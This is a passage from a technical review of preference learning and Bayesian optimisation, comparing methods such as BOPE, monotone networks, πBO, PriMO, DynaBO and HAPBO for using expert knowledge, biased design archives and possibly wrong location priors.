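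On ZDT3, the facts Informed starts with nearly determine the best designs. The expert's utility is highest when both outcomes have reached their thresholds, and Informed is given both thresholds. As long as its learned curves keep rising up to those points, any positive weights lead to the same best designs, so it matters little here that the true function is a product and the learned one is a sum.

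The DTLZ2 results are of little use for comparing the methods, because a good learned function could hardly score higher than a bad one. Any design whose third outcome is at least halfway along its range has a utility of 0.7, and every method scored at least 0.700. The other two outcomes added at most about 0.003 in the random search for the upper bound.

On WATER, all three models reached 0.208 with biased samples, which is about half of the upper bound and slightly better than any of them did with random samples. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models needed more examples, but that may not be enough if the sum is the wrong kind of function for an expert who cares so much about products. The search is unlikely to have caused the low scores, because WATER has only three design variables in the list by Tanabe and Ishibuchi and the experiment fixes one of them, so 800 tests should cover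 the other two well.

### A poor ranking and a good car

Informed scored 0.803 on CAR, the near-optimal result mentioned earlier, although its learned function had a tau of only 0.06. Linear had a much better tau of 0.55 on ZDT3 with random samples, but its search reached only 0.355 out of 1.

Khan and colleagues explain that the facts are probably enough to guide the search into a region of good designs, where the biased examples make the learned function accurate enough. The CAR expert's formula supports this explanation. Its largest term gives 0.7 to every design whose third outcome has reached the halfway point. Since the best random design has a utility of 0.816, the utilities of these designs differ by at most about 0.116. Ranking two of them in the wrong order lowers tau as much as any other mistake, but choosing the worse one loses the engineer little utility.

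Designs below the threshold can be far worse, since the term gives 0.175 instead of 0.7 if the third outcome is only a quarter of the way along its range. Informed is given the threshold and the direction from the start, which should lead it to favour designs that reach the threshold. It also did reasonably well on the rest of the utility, since 0.803 is most of the way from 0.7 to 0.816.

The other two models had to learn the importance of the third outcome from an archive in which nearly every design probably had enough of it. The engineer with three successful crash boxes was in the same situation, and the scores suggest that the models made the same mistake. Three designs past the threshold would bring the average over five runs to at least 0.42. Linear averaged 0.310 and Adaptable 0.388, so at most two runs of each model can have returned such a design.

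### Comparison with Gaussian processes and BOPE

The 2023 version doesn't include the kernel models in its optimisation test. The 2025 version adds the Gaussian process and BOPE, a method by Lin and colleagues that normally asks the expert new questions during the search. Khan and colleagues report that Informed did best on all four problems, with both random and biased samples of ten examples. It did about equally well with expected improvement and with a related acquisition function that accounts for uncertainty about the utility function.

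WATER is another case in which the better ranking did not lead to the better result. After ten random examples, the Gaussian process had a tau of 0.69 against 0.64 for Informed, but the search with Informed still found better designs.

It is hard to tell how large the advantage was because the 2025 version plots these scores without listing them. The comparison with BOPE is also unclear, because Khan and colleagues don't say whether their BOPE baseline could ask the expert questions. If it couldn't, they compared Informed with a version of BOPE that lacked its main advantage. The abstract's claim that the method outperforms Gaussian processes and BOPE "across four domains" is best read as applying only to these optimisation runs, since the Gaussian process won the ranking comparison on WATER with random samples.

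### A trial with real engineers

The 2023 version also reports how the method worked on Continental's pinch-detection system, which has 15 settings and 9 outcomes. Khan and colleagues trained the utility function on 30 historical examples. Experts supplied eight rules that each ranked the examples differently, so the learned function had to be a compromise between them. Each ranking contains 435 pairs, so the eight rankings give up to 3,480 comparisons, though all are between the same 30 examples.

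The team then applied the method to seven product variants and compared the results with the experts' solutions on four quality metrics. For six of the seven variants, the method matched or beat the experts on every metric. Three experts also judged the results competitive with manual tuning.

The trial is good evidence that the whole system can be useful at work. Matching the experts on all four metrics is a demanding test, because a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. It is also the only test by Khan and colleagues in which the facts came from people who could be wrong. But the trial is only weak evidence that expert knowledge corrects a biased archive. The team did not run Adaptable, Linear or a Gaussian process on the same variants, so we can't tell how much the experts' facts contributed. They also don't describe how skewed the 30 examples were.

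### How far the results can be trusted

In the simulations, Khan and colleagues took the directions and limits from the hidden utility function, so every fact was correct. Neither version tests a misplaced limit or a wrong direction. The scores for Informed therefore apply to correct knowledge, and less accurate knowledge should usually give worse results.

The simulations also supply all the facts at once, both the directions and the limits. An engineer can easily say that a lower peak force is better, but may find it much harder to say where the benefit stops. The CAR formula suggests that the threshold accounted for much of the improvement in that case. Running the search once with only the directions and once with only the limits would test this.

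The experiments also don't test Informed without any ranked examples, using only the same facts and averaging over its prior. On ZDT3 this version might do nearly as well as the full method, and on CAR the biased examples improved the ranking so little that they may not have helped the search much either. Without this test, it is unclear whether the expert's facts corrected what the model learned from the biased sample or made the sample unnecessary.

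The simulated experts never make mistakes, whereas people do, and not always in the way the logistic model assumes. *Preference learning of latent decision utilities with a human-like model* found that a model based on cognitive science inferred people's preferences significantly better than variants of the logistic model. Errors in the answers would make the ranking less informative and could make correct facts even more valuable, but they could also make all the learned functions too poor for the facts to help enough. The experiments don't show which would happen.

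Finally, each problem has only one utility function, and CAR and DTLZ2 share the same formula. Khan and colleagues chose the trade-offs arbitrarily, after checking that the best design wasn't trivial. All the functions contain thresholds at exactly half the range, a shape that Informed's curves express well. An expert with a target value in the middle, or with thresholds that depend on other outcomes, would be a harder test. The experiment shows that the facts can help, and repeating it with many randomly chosen utility functions would show how often they do.

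### Should a company keep its failed trials?

The 2023 version concludes that unbiased samples are important and advises engineers to log all their trials, not just the final results. This seems at odds with its finding that biased samples were no problem for the search with Informed. The advice makes more sense for the other models. On CAR, switching from biased to random samples raised Adaptable's score from 0.388 to 0.585 and Linear's from 0.310 to 0.497, while Informed gained only 0.003. A company that isn't sure it can state the right thresholds therefore has good reason to log its failed trials too.

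Even for Informed, a random sample gave a far better ranking on CAR than a biased one. That would matter to an engineer comparing several finished designs, or choosing from a short list that doesn't include the best one.

However, Khan and colleagues did not test a complete log. They compared the best of 1,000 random designs with designs chosen at random, and an engineer's trials fit neither group. She tends to start from settings that worked before, as did the chemists who ran almost all their reactions at pH 8. Her log would leave some regions empty, but it should also contain near misses, such as a crash box that was light but absorbed too little energy. One failure of that kind was enough to correct the learned function in the crash-box example. For this purpose, a log of fifty serious attempts could be more useful than fifty random designs.

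## Does knowledge of the function's shape still help when the expert can be asked during the search?

An engineer who is available during the search can judge poor designs, which an archive of successes lacks. The algorithm can show her a light crash box that absorbs almost no energy next to a box from the archive, and she can say within seconds which she prefers. With enough of these answers, the algorithm might no longer need her statements about the shape of the utility function. In the experiments so far, knowing the shape still improved the search, but none started from an archive of successes.

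### Choosing the questions

Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration (BOPE), the method of Lin and colleagues, alternates between two stages. In the experimentation stage, the algorithm tests one or more designs and updates its model of the outcomes. In the preference exploration stage, the expert compares pairs of outcomes, and each answer updates the surrogate utility g before the next question. At the end, she sees the outcomes of all tested designs and picks one herself, so an error in g alone can't leave her with a bad design.

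Each question uses the pair of outcomes with the highest expected utility of the best option:

EUBO(y, y′) = E[max(g(y), g(y′))],

where the average is over the posterior of g. Suppose the model estimates the utility of box C at 1.0 and of box A at 0.95, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 because both are in the archive. Box D is unlike anything in the archive, and its estimate is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, EUBO is 1.03 for C and A but 1.20 for C and D, so the algorithm asks about D. A box with an estimate of −2 and the same uncertainty as D would give only 1.00 when paired with C. The formula therefore favours outcomes that are uncertain but could plausibly be good, which are also the ones that can mislead a search.

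Lin and colleagues prove that if the expert never errs, asking her about the pair with the highest EUBO gives the largest expected increase in the utility of the outcome the algorithm then recommends. If she does err, the increase falls short of this maximum by at most 0.43 times the noise level in her choices. Wu and Gardner's *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) derives an exact formula for a closely related measure of a comparison's value. Choosing comparisons by this measure often outperformed existing rules on their benchmarks.

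### Filling the gaps in an archive

One question to the engineer is enough to correct the error in the earlier example, where the ranking of three successful crash boxes led the search to the useless box D. If she says she prefers C to D, the weight w1 on energy absorption must be above 1/3, which rules out every weight that puts D above C.

When the archive also held box E, the ranking required w1 to be below 0.2. The answer about D requires w1 to be above 1/3, so the engineer now knows that a weighted sum can't represent her preferences. She could not have learned this from the archive alone.

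Lin and colleagues' algorithm can query the expert about hypothetical outcomes, so nobody has to build or simulate D first. Deciding which outcomes to consider is difficult because a narrow range may exclude relevant ones, while a wide range includes many that no design can produce, such as a weightless box that absorbs everything. In their simulations, choosing questions from the full range of each measurement tended to waste questions on impossible combinations. Their better strategy draws one plausible version of f from the outcome model and limits the questions to outcomes that this version could produce.

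Asking the expert takes little time. In pilot studies at Meta, data scientists and machine-learning engineers took 8 to 13 seconds on average to compare two outcomes with four to nine measurements each, and they made errors about 10 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues estimate that 75 comparisons take around 15 minutes, about as long as one simulation of the star-shaped crash box.

The expert doesn't have to be available throughout the search either. In simulations with the same error rate, asking all 75 questions after the first batch of tests produced designs about as good as those from asking 25 after each of three batches. The differences were not statistically significant over 30 repetitions.

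### A neural network that knows the direction

BOPE's Gaussian process doesn't encode whether a higher value of a measurement is better or worse. Wang and colleagues replace it with a neural network built on the assumption that utility never falls when a measurement improves.

The network gets this property from positive weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed activation function to the total. If all weights are positive and the activation function always rises, improving a measurement can only raise the total in every unit, and therefore the final output. Wang and colleagues make each weight positive by taking the exponential of a freely adjustable number. Such networks can approximate any reasonably smooth monotone function, including products, which the sums of curves used by Khan and colleagues can't represent.

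However, the network is not guaranteed to be monotone, because its activation function, Swish (z · sigmoid(z)), falls from 0 to about −0.28 as z increases, and only then rises. This probably matters little, because two activation functions that always rise gave similar results.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty on each comparison. The penalty is zero if g puts the preferred outcome ahead by a sufficient margin, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. To measure uncertainty, Wang and colleagues train eight networks on the same answers from different random starting weights. Where the networks' outputs differ, the utility is uncertain. Comparisons don't determine the scale of utility, so the method rescales each network's output before combining the eight.

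Wang and colleagues also tried sampling from a posterior over network weights with the No-U-Turn sampler, which Khan and colleagues use, but it worked badly. Comparisons determine only the relative sizes of the weights, whereas the prior treated each weight as independent. Even for a weighted sum of two measurements, the sampled weights reached a correlation of 0.95 only after about 100 comparisons, where 1 means their ratio is settled. Khan and colleagues' model has far fewer parameters than a neural network, but it may have a milder version of this problem.

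### Results on six problems

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six problems with simulated experts. The last two columns show how often each model correctly predicted the expert's preference between two random outcomes after learning from 10 or 20 comparisons.

| Problem | Design variables | Outcomes | Expert's utility | Gaussian process | Monotone networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 3 | 2 | Weighted sum | 90% | 92% |
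| VLMOP3 | 2 | 3 | Sum of exponential curves | 86% | 92% |
| ZDT1 | 10 | 2 | Weighted sum plus a product | 92% | 96% |
| OSY | 6 | 8 | Sum of squares | 82% | 88% |
| VehicleSafety | 5 | 3 | Product of rising curves | 82% | 86% |
| CarCabDesign | 7 | 9 | Product | 84% | 96% |

The networks are ahead on every problem, but the percentages are rough. They are all multiples of two, which suggests that each comes from 50 test pairs. If so, the 4-point lead on VehicleSafety is a difference of two pairs.

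The optimisation runs are a better test. Each began with 16 or 32 tested designs and 10 or 20 comparisons, and each round added one test and one comparison. The expert's utility comparisons had a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues repeated every run 20 times and measured simple regret, which is based on the best design tested so far.

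The monotone networks had the lowest regret of the methods that learned the utility function, except on DTLZ2, where a weighted sum did slightly better because the expert's utility was also a weighted sum. The networks could reach a regret below 0.001, and several runs on VehicleSafety and CarCabDesign reached 0.00001, at which point the researchers stopped them. But these two problems and OSY have a best design at a corner of the search range, where Bayesian optimisation tends to sample anyway.

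The weighted sum also had positive weights, so it had the same information about direction as the networks, but it still did worse on the other five problems. Knowing the direction is evidently not enough if the family of functions is wrong, as with the straight line fitted to successful crash boxes.

The networks also outperformed the Gaussian process when the expert's answers had no errors and when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. The larger error is severe on VehicleSafety, where utilities span only about 0.6. An expert comparing two outcomes half that range apart would choose correctly only 73 percent of the time. The Gaussian process deteriorated badly under these conditions, while the networks still worked reasonably well. This makes sense, because a monotone function can't rank a worse measurement above a better one, even when it is fitted to wrong answers.

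### How much of the gain comes from knowing the direction?

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, again with 20 repetitions. Using one network instead of eight increased the regret, and so did allowing negative weights. Allowing negative weights is the more relevant change here because it alters the knowledge about the expert built into the model but not the type of model.

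But the networks without the monotonicity constraint still beat the Gaussian process. So part of the full method's advantage comes from something other than prior knowledge, such as the networks' flexibility or the way they learn from comparisons. Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves without a breakdown, so it is hard to say how large each part is.

A fairer test would give the Gaussian process the same knowledge. *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (Moss, Astfalck and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to do this. The method starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a function that fits the data. At each step, an extra term pushes the function towards satisfying a stated condition. In an example with one input, the condition is that the function must not decrease from one grid point to the next.

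Moss and colleagues ran this monotone Gaussian process on the same six problems, using the code from the neural-network study. It improved on the ordinary Gaussian process on all six and often matched the monotone networks. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the new method also had to choose designs from a list of candidates instead of following the slope of the acquisition function. Still, adding monotonicity helped two very different kinds of model, so the benefit is probably not specific to neural networks. However, both studies used the same simulated experts, whose preferences were all in fact monotone.

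The method uses only the data to estimate how smooth the function is, before applying the monotonicity condition. Moss and colleagues warn that this can introduce a bias, which could matter with a skewed archive. With an archive of near-identical successes, the method would apply the condition too late to correct a poor smoothness estimate.

Knowledge of direction can also go into the search instead of the utility model. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Gradients* (Ip, Chakrabarty et al., 2024) adds a step to BOPE that searches near a promising design for one that is better on every measurement. Over 100 runs on each of four problems, this gave lower regret than BOPE without the step, provided the algorithm ran extra tests to find which way to move. But the step can't help a search that has settled on box D. D is as light as a box can be, so if no equally light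 box absorbs more, no design improves on D in every respect.

### When the expert may compare only tested outcomes

Wang and colleagues allow questions only about outcomes that the search has already observed. They argue that an expert shown hypothetical outcomes may be disappointed to learn that no design can achieve them. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction. Its method also drops the assumption that the expert has a single utility function, since she might put cost first on one occasion and safety first on another.

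The restriction preserves part of the skew in an archive. At first, the engineer can compare only successes with one another. If g overrates D, the search will probably simulate D, and she can then reject it, which wastes one test. But if g underrates a good type of box, the search may never test one, so she may never be asked the question that would correct g. The acquisition function sometimes tests designs with uncertain utility, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

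Wang and colleagues found that the Gaussian process did worse when it could ask the expert only about tested outcomes. In an example run on ZDT1, this restricted version moved closer to the Pareto front over 25 rounds but remained far from the designs the expert liked best. Allowing questions about hypothetical outcomes improved the result, but the monotone networks still did better, even though they asked only about tested outcomes. This suggests that knowing the direction of the expert's preferences can partly make up for a poorer choice of questions. The two kinds of questions were compared only for the Gaussian process, so we don't know whether the networks would also benefit from hypothetical outcomes.

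### Prior answers from a virtual passenger

Prior knowledge can also be ready-made answers. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) set out to adapt an automated car to its passenger. The car's planner has five settings that determine how strongly it avoids things like hard braking and fast cornering. The passenger experiences two drives and says which was better. Learning the passenger's preferences from scratch takes many drives, some of them unpleasant.

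The researchers therefore built a virtual passenger, which gives a simulated drive a higher utility the more closely it resembles human driving. Skilled drivers had driven 22 laps of a 2.4 km track in five styles, and the researchers used four of those styles to build the virtual passenger. They used the fifth to define a simulated real passenger, whose preferences the algorithm had to learn.

Trying five values for each setting gives 3,125 combinations and almost 4.9 million pairs. Theiner and colleagues kept the 243 pairs with the largest differences in the virtual passenger's utility and used the virtual passenger's answers to them as starting data. These pairs mostly rule out bad driving styles without restricting the search to the virtual passenger's favourite. The model treats the virtual answers as much noisier than the real passenger's, so the real answers outweigh them when the two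 disagree.

In one run, the search with prior answers started at a regret that took the standard search about 60 rounds, or 120 drives, to reach. It also did consistently better over five trials of each method, and it mostly avoided extreme speeds and uncomfortable combinations of braking and cornering. But five trials are few, and no human passenger took part. The simulated passenger judged drives by the same kind of formula as the virtual one and came from the same group of skilled drivers on the same track, so a passenger with unusual tastes would be a harder test.

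The study's 22 laps are a selected sample, since they contain only competent driving. To make up for the missing failures, the virtual passenger scores simulated drives across the whole range of settings, on the assumption that driving unlike any of the laps is bad. An engineer could treat an archive of successful crash boxes the same way. The search would then reject box D without asking her, but it would also reject a new kind of box that was better than anything in the archive.

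### What if the search started from an archive of successes?

Lin and colleagues start each search with designs spread across the whole design space, and Wang and colleagues follow their set-up. The first comparisons can therefore include poor outcomes as well as good ones. The results show that knowing the direction helps when answers are few or unreliable, but they don't show whether it corrects a sample selected by outcome.

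The benefit could be larger with such a sample. In the ranking tests by Khan and colleagues, knowing the expert's facts gave almost no advantage with fifty random examples but kept most of its advantage with fifty successes. The benefit could also be smaller, because one question about D corrected the crash-box example without any statement about shape. A direct test would give an archive of successes to the networks, with and without the restriction to positive weights, and count the questions each version needs to reach the same regret. Running the test with hypothetical outcomes and again with tested ones would show how much of the skew the restriction preserves.

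The monotone models are also given only the directions, not the thresholds that Khan and colleagues gave their method, and the directions alone aren't enough to determine whether C is better than D. An engineer with 15 minutes should therefore state the directions, which is easy, and spend the rest of the time comparing archived successes with plausible failures.

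## Do beliefs about where good designs lie help, and what if they are wrong?

An engineer who has run crash simulations for years may also have beliefs about the designs themselves, for instance that the best boxes usually have walls about 2 mm thick. A location prior expresses such a belief as a probability distribution. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability π(x) that design x is the best one. The engineer could draw a curve over wall thickness that peaks at 2 mm.

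The 2 mm belief may no longer be true when the next car has more room for the box, but shape knowledge will be, because it concerns outcomes rather than designs.

Most research on location priors comes from machine learning, where the "design" is a set of hyperparameters, the settings of a training program. People who tune these settings often know roughly which values work. For example, many users of the training method Adam know that its best learning rate is often near 0.001. Most of the evidence on wrong beliefs also comes from this research, because Khan and colleagues gave their method only correct facts.

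### What a location prior can and can't repair

In the crash-box example, the surrogate utility g learned from three successes scores the useless box D above the good box C. If the engineer adds a location prior that favours walls like those of C, the search will test C and its neighbours first, but it will still return D if it ever tests it.

The prior is enough if the budget runs out while the search is still among designs that g ranks well. Correct thresholds seem to have kept the search among such designs on the car side-impact problem, where it found a near-optimal design although g ranked designs poorly overall. An accurate location prior could do the same. Such a prior could also be enough if the engineer herself chooses the final design from all those tested, because C would be among them and she would reject D.

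However, most methods weaken the prior as the search proceeds, on the assumption that test results are more reliable than the expert. This makes sense in machine learning, where each test measures the quantity of interest, such as the error of the trained model. But if g is fixed and wrong, further tests reveal only g(f(x)), so the search increasingly follows g's errors as the prior fades.

A permanent limit on wall thickness would exclude D from the search. But Hvarfner and colleagues warn that narrowing the search space can also exclude important regions. No amount of data can undo such a limit, just as none can undo a wrong hard constraint on the utility function.

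### Combining the belief with test results

Souza, Nardi and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum*, introduced a method called BOPrO. It calls a design good if its result would fall among the best 5 percent of those seen so far. Let P(x) be the expert's prior, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and M(x) the probability that x is good according to the model fitted to the tests. BOPrO calculates two scores:

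good(x) = P(x) · M(x)^(t/β)

bad(x) = (1 − P(x)) · (1 − M(x))^(t/β)

Here t is the current round number, and β, which Souza and colleagues set to 10, determines how long the prior matters. The method tests the design with the highest ratio of good to bad.

Suppose the expert gives thick walls a P of 0.9 and thin walls 0.1, while the model gives thick walls an M of 0.1 and thin walls 0.9. If these numbers stay the same, thick walls have the higher ratio before round 10, the two tie at round 10, and thin walls have the higher ratio after that. So β, which is 10 here, is the round at which a belief and an equally strong but opposite model prediction cancel out.

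On four benchmarks, BOPrO with a strong prior needed an average of 15 rounds to match what a standard Bayesian optimiser achieved in 100, but Souza and colleagues had placed the prior very close to the true optimum. A test on the design of specialised computer chips is more realistic because the priors came from a developer who was not involved in the study. BOPrO achieved speed-ups of 2.68, 1.06 and 10.4 times over the developer's own settings in the three applications, so the developer evidently knew where good designs lay without knowing the best one.

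Souza and colleagues show that BOPrO recovered from a wrong prior in one run on a function of one variable. The prior favoured a local optimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. BOPrO searched there first, then moved on and found the global optimum within 20 rounds. One variable is an easy case, since a few tests cover the whole range.

Hvarfner and colleagues' method, πBO, is simpler and works with many acquisition functions. It multiplies the acquisition function α(x) by the prior raised to a shrinking power:

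α(x) · π(x)^(β/n),

where n is the number of the round. The prior must be positive everywhere, since a design with a prior of zero would never be tested.

In the earlier example of Bayesian optimisation, two crash boxes had expected improvements of 0.14 and 0.31. Suppose the expert's prior is four times as high for the box with 0.14. With β = 10, the prior multiplies that box's relative score by 4¹⁰, or about a million, in round 1. In round 10 the factor is 4, which still keeps that box ahead. If the model's predictions don't change, the other box takes the lead in round 18.

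Hvarfner and colleagues prove that πBO with expected improvement converges at the usual rate whatever the prior. But in a search limited to 20 tests, a wrong prior can determine nearly every design tested.

### PriMO: a prior for each objective

*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) extends location priors to several objectives. Its method, PriMO, takes one prior per objective. For a crash box, the engineer could say which designs they expect to have the lowest peak force and, separately, which they expect to be the lightest.

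In each round, PriMO turns the objectives into a weighted sum with new random weights, so that different rounds look for different compromises. With probability 0.25, it ignores the priors. Otherwise it picks one of them at random and multiplies the acquisition function by

π(x)^exp(−n²/d),

where n is the number of tests that Bayesian optimisation has chosen so far and d is the number of design variables.

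This exponent shrinks much faster than the 10/n of the original πBO. The table shows both for four design variables, along with exp(−n/d), the exponent in the software package version of πBO that Basu and colleagues used for comparison.

| n | πBO as published | πBO as tested | PriMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.08 | almost 0 |

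If the prior favours one design over another by four to one, then after four tests it multiplies their relative score by 32 in the published πBO but by only 1.03 in PriMO. Basu and colleagues write that PriMO relies less on the priors after about ten tests, but by their formula the priors have almost no influence after four tests when there are four variables, or after six when there are seven. PriMO also ignores the priors a quarter of the time, so they noticeably affect only about three or four tests in a run.

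Before this phase, PriMO runs approximate tests that need less computation, such as training a neural network for fewer passes through the data. Together they use the equivalent of five full tests, and PriMO runs them without the priors.

### How PriMO did with good and bad priors

Basu and colleagues tested PriMO on eight benchmarks for tuning neural networks, with four or seven design variables and two objectives, prediction error and training cost. Each run had a budget of 20 full evaluations and was repeated with 25 random seeds. They measured success by the dominated hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of outcomes that some tested design matches or beats on both objectives, up to a fixed poor reference point.

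The priors are based on 100,000 random settings evaluated for each benchmark. A good prior for an objective is a normal distribution centred almost exactly on the best setting found, and a bad prior is centred on the worst. Both have a standard deviation of 0.25. In the mixed condition, one objective has a good prior and the other a bad one.

With good priors, PriMO had the best average rank of the main methods compared. The appendix compares it with BO+RW, Bayesian optimisation with random weights and no prior. The figures are the lowest values each method found in any of its 25 runs.

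| Benchmark | Error, BO+RW | Error, PriMO | Cost, BO+RW | Cost, PriMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.185 | 11.27 | 10.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.218 | 0.178 | 707 | 696 |
| Language modelling | 0.605 | 0.586 | 117.9 | 119.5 |
| Translation | 0.347 | 0.303 | 4140 | 4120 |
| LCBench 126026 | 0.0390 | 0.0307 | 1.43 | 14.97 |
| LCBench 146212 | 0.0841 | 0.0509 | 9.49 | 7.94 |
| LCBench 168330 | 0.473 | 0.379 | 48.96 | 50.77 |
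| LCBench 168868 | 0.0353 | 0.0284 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 |

PriMO found a lower error on all eight benchmarks. On cost, it did better on four, tied on one and did worse on three. On LCBench 126026, the lowest cost it found was ten times the lowest BO+RW found. These results are the best of 25 runs, so they show what each method can reach more than what a user should expect from one run.

With good priors, the πBO version did about as well as PriMO, and the difference between them was negligible after 20 evaluations. The good priors were very accurate, which partly explains why a prior can help so much while affecting only a few tests. A single test near the best setting for an objective already achieves most of what is possible on that objective.

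With bad priors for both objectives, PriMO started poorly but recovered. How far it recovered is not entirely clear, because Basu and colleagues report in the main text that it ended slightly behind BO+RW and two other methods without priors, with no statistically significant difference, but in the appendix that it was significantly better than every baseline except BO+RW. Neither account shows an advantage over BO+RW, which is plain Bayesian optimisation, so the bad priors slowed early progress with no demonstrated benefit later. With mixed priors, PriMO ranked first, but in the appendix its lead over BO+RW was again not significant.

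PriMO clearly beat the πBO version when the priors were bad. Basu and colleagues attribute this to PriMO's faster decay, but the runs also started differently. The πBO version drew its first four or seven tests from the priors, so bad priors determined how it used up to a third of its budget before Bayesian optimisation started. The published πBO, with its exponent of 10/n, would probably have recovered even more slowly.

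These experiments have no learned utility function, and every test measures the true error and cost. They show that a search can recover from a wrong location prior when its measurements are right, but not that it can recover when g is wrong too.

Experts would also rarely recommend the worst of 100,000 settings. A belief in that setting does a lot of damage at first, but one terrible result is enough to cast doubt on it. A belief that leads to mediocre designs could be harder to correct, because the results don't look obviously wrong.

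### Why a long-run guarantee says little about 20 tests

Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, let users add new priors during the search. Their method, DynaBO, fades each prior according to its age and adds up the faded priors to weight the acquisition function. Fehring and colleagues prove that misleading priors make no difference in the long run:

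simple regret of DynaBO − simple regret without priors → 0

as the number of tests grows, with probability one.

The proof assumes that a Gaussian process correctly describes the black-box function and that users supply a finite number of priors, each continuous and positive everywhere. It also assumes that the acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to its prediction. Under these assumptions, ordinary Bayesian optimisation eventually finds the best design. DynaBO does too, because the priors' influence fades and the method eventually behaves like ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

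But a search could waste its first thousand tests, then work normally, and still satisfy the same statement. To get a sense of the timescale, suppose a wrong prior gives a design only 1 percent of the prior's peak value. Fehring and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of tests, so β is 2 for a budget of 20. The prior then multiplies the design's score by 0.16 at test 5 and by 0.63 at test 20. If β stayed at 2, the factor would not reach 0.995 until about test 2,000.

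They also prove a bound on the total regret over a limited number of tests when the prior concentrates the search on a small region. The bound can't hold in general if that region excludes the best design, although they state that it does. If every design in the region is at least 0.1 worse than the best one, T tests there give a total regret of at least 0.1·T, but the bound can grow more slowly than T. The result is therefore useful only when the prior is roughly right.

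The theory does not cover the main experiments, because they use random forests (models that average many decision trees) and expected improvement. With deceptive priors and a budget of 500 tests, the search recovered when it used Gaussian processes, but when it used random forests, it recovered only if DynaBO could reject priors.

*Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (Hennig, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for a fixed budget. Its method builds on successive halving, which tests many candidates briefly, discards the worse half and tests the rest for longer. An expert predicts each candidate's final performance, and the method uses these predictions to determine when it can stop early. A misleading prediction can delay stopping, but the method never exceeds the budget of ordinary successive halving. The best priors saved about 80 percent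 of the budget on an artificial problem and 35 percent on LCBench, and reversed rankings caused no noticeable harm. A bad prior can still eliminate the savings that a good one would bring, so the abstract's claim that misleading priors cause no degradation is imprecise.

### Detecting a wrong belief

DynaBO checks each prior before using it. It draws some designs from the prior and others from around the best design so far, and scores both groups with an optimistic estimate from the model. It rejects the prior if the prior's designs score worse on average than the others by more than a set margin. Fehring and colleagues suggest treating a rejection as a warning that the user can overrule.

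This check reduced the harm from deceptive priors on all problems except one, a language-modelling task where it often missed them. It also rejected some helpful priors on two other tasks, which slowed the search until the user supplied the next prior. The results with "local" priors, which favour good designs similar to the current best, are perhaps more relevant to real experts, because Fehring and colleagues suspect that people's beliefs look like this. These priors usually helped, though less than better-informed ones. On one image-recognition task they made the results worse.

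*DisCoMBO* (Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting, 2026) compares the expert's suggestion with a model of which designs go with good results. It scores the suggestion from 0 (very surprising under the model) to 1 (a good fit) and rejects it if the score is below a threshold. If the model is a single normal distribution over wall thickness, for example, a suggestion two standard deviations from the mean scores about 0.05.

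Seng and colleagues tested the detection on two problems, one from machine learning and one from materials science, after 10, 20 and 30 percent of the budget had been used. It distinguished helpful from misleading priors better than DynaBO's check did. When they forced DisCoMBO to accept a misleading prior, the search still recovered over time because it consults the expert less and less often.

DisCoMBO also uses this score to measure uncertainty, and gives low scores to designs unlike those in its training data. When those data are skewed, an engineer who correctly recommends an unexplored kind of crash box could fail the test, while one who recommends a familiar kind would pass.

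### Limiting the damage without detecting the error

Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, neither test the belief nor let it fade. The expert describes it in ordinary language, and a language model translates the description into a fixed vocabulary, from which a program calculates a value π(x) between 0 and 1 for every design. The search then multiplies the acquisition function by

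(1 − a) + a · π(x),

where a is the level of trust, between 0.1 and 0.9. Even with the highest trust and a π of 0, the multiplier is 0.1, so a wrong belief can reduce a design's score at most tenfold.

For expected improvement without measurement noise, Giroux and colleagues prove that using the belief multiplies the usual regret bound by at most 1/(1 − a(1 − π(x\*))), where a is the trust placed in the belief and π(x\*) is the value it gives the best design, x\*. With a trust of 0.9, this factor is 10 if π(x\*) is 0, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. Errors about other designs don't affect the factor. Because the factor applies to a bound on regret, an engineer can't use it to work out how many of her 20 tests a wrong belief will waste.

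Giroux and colleagues varied the quality of the belief by altering four test functions with 6 to 15 variables. They gave the language model the altered function as the expert's belief and then searched the original. The correlation between the two functions was about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. HAPBO had the lowest average regret at all three levels, although its advantage shrank as the belief got worse. A correlation of 0.1 is still slightly positive, so the worst belief was nearly useless rather than misleading.

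Giroux and colleagues tested misleading beliefs on 40 hyperparameter problems by describing the worst known setting as the best. HAPBO again fell behind early, but then recovered better than the other methods that used the belief, except one that consults a language model during the search. They acknowledge that a misleading belief can still make HAPBO perform worse than plain Bayesian optimisation when the budget is small.

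Given sensible beliefs, HAPBO had an average regret of 0.0026 on the same 40 problems, compared with 0.0092 for Bayesian optimisation without a prior. About 70 percent of the difference came from one of the five families of problems, tuning random forests. The prior did not improve results on two of the families.

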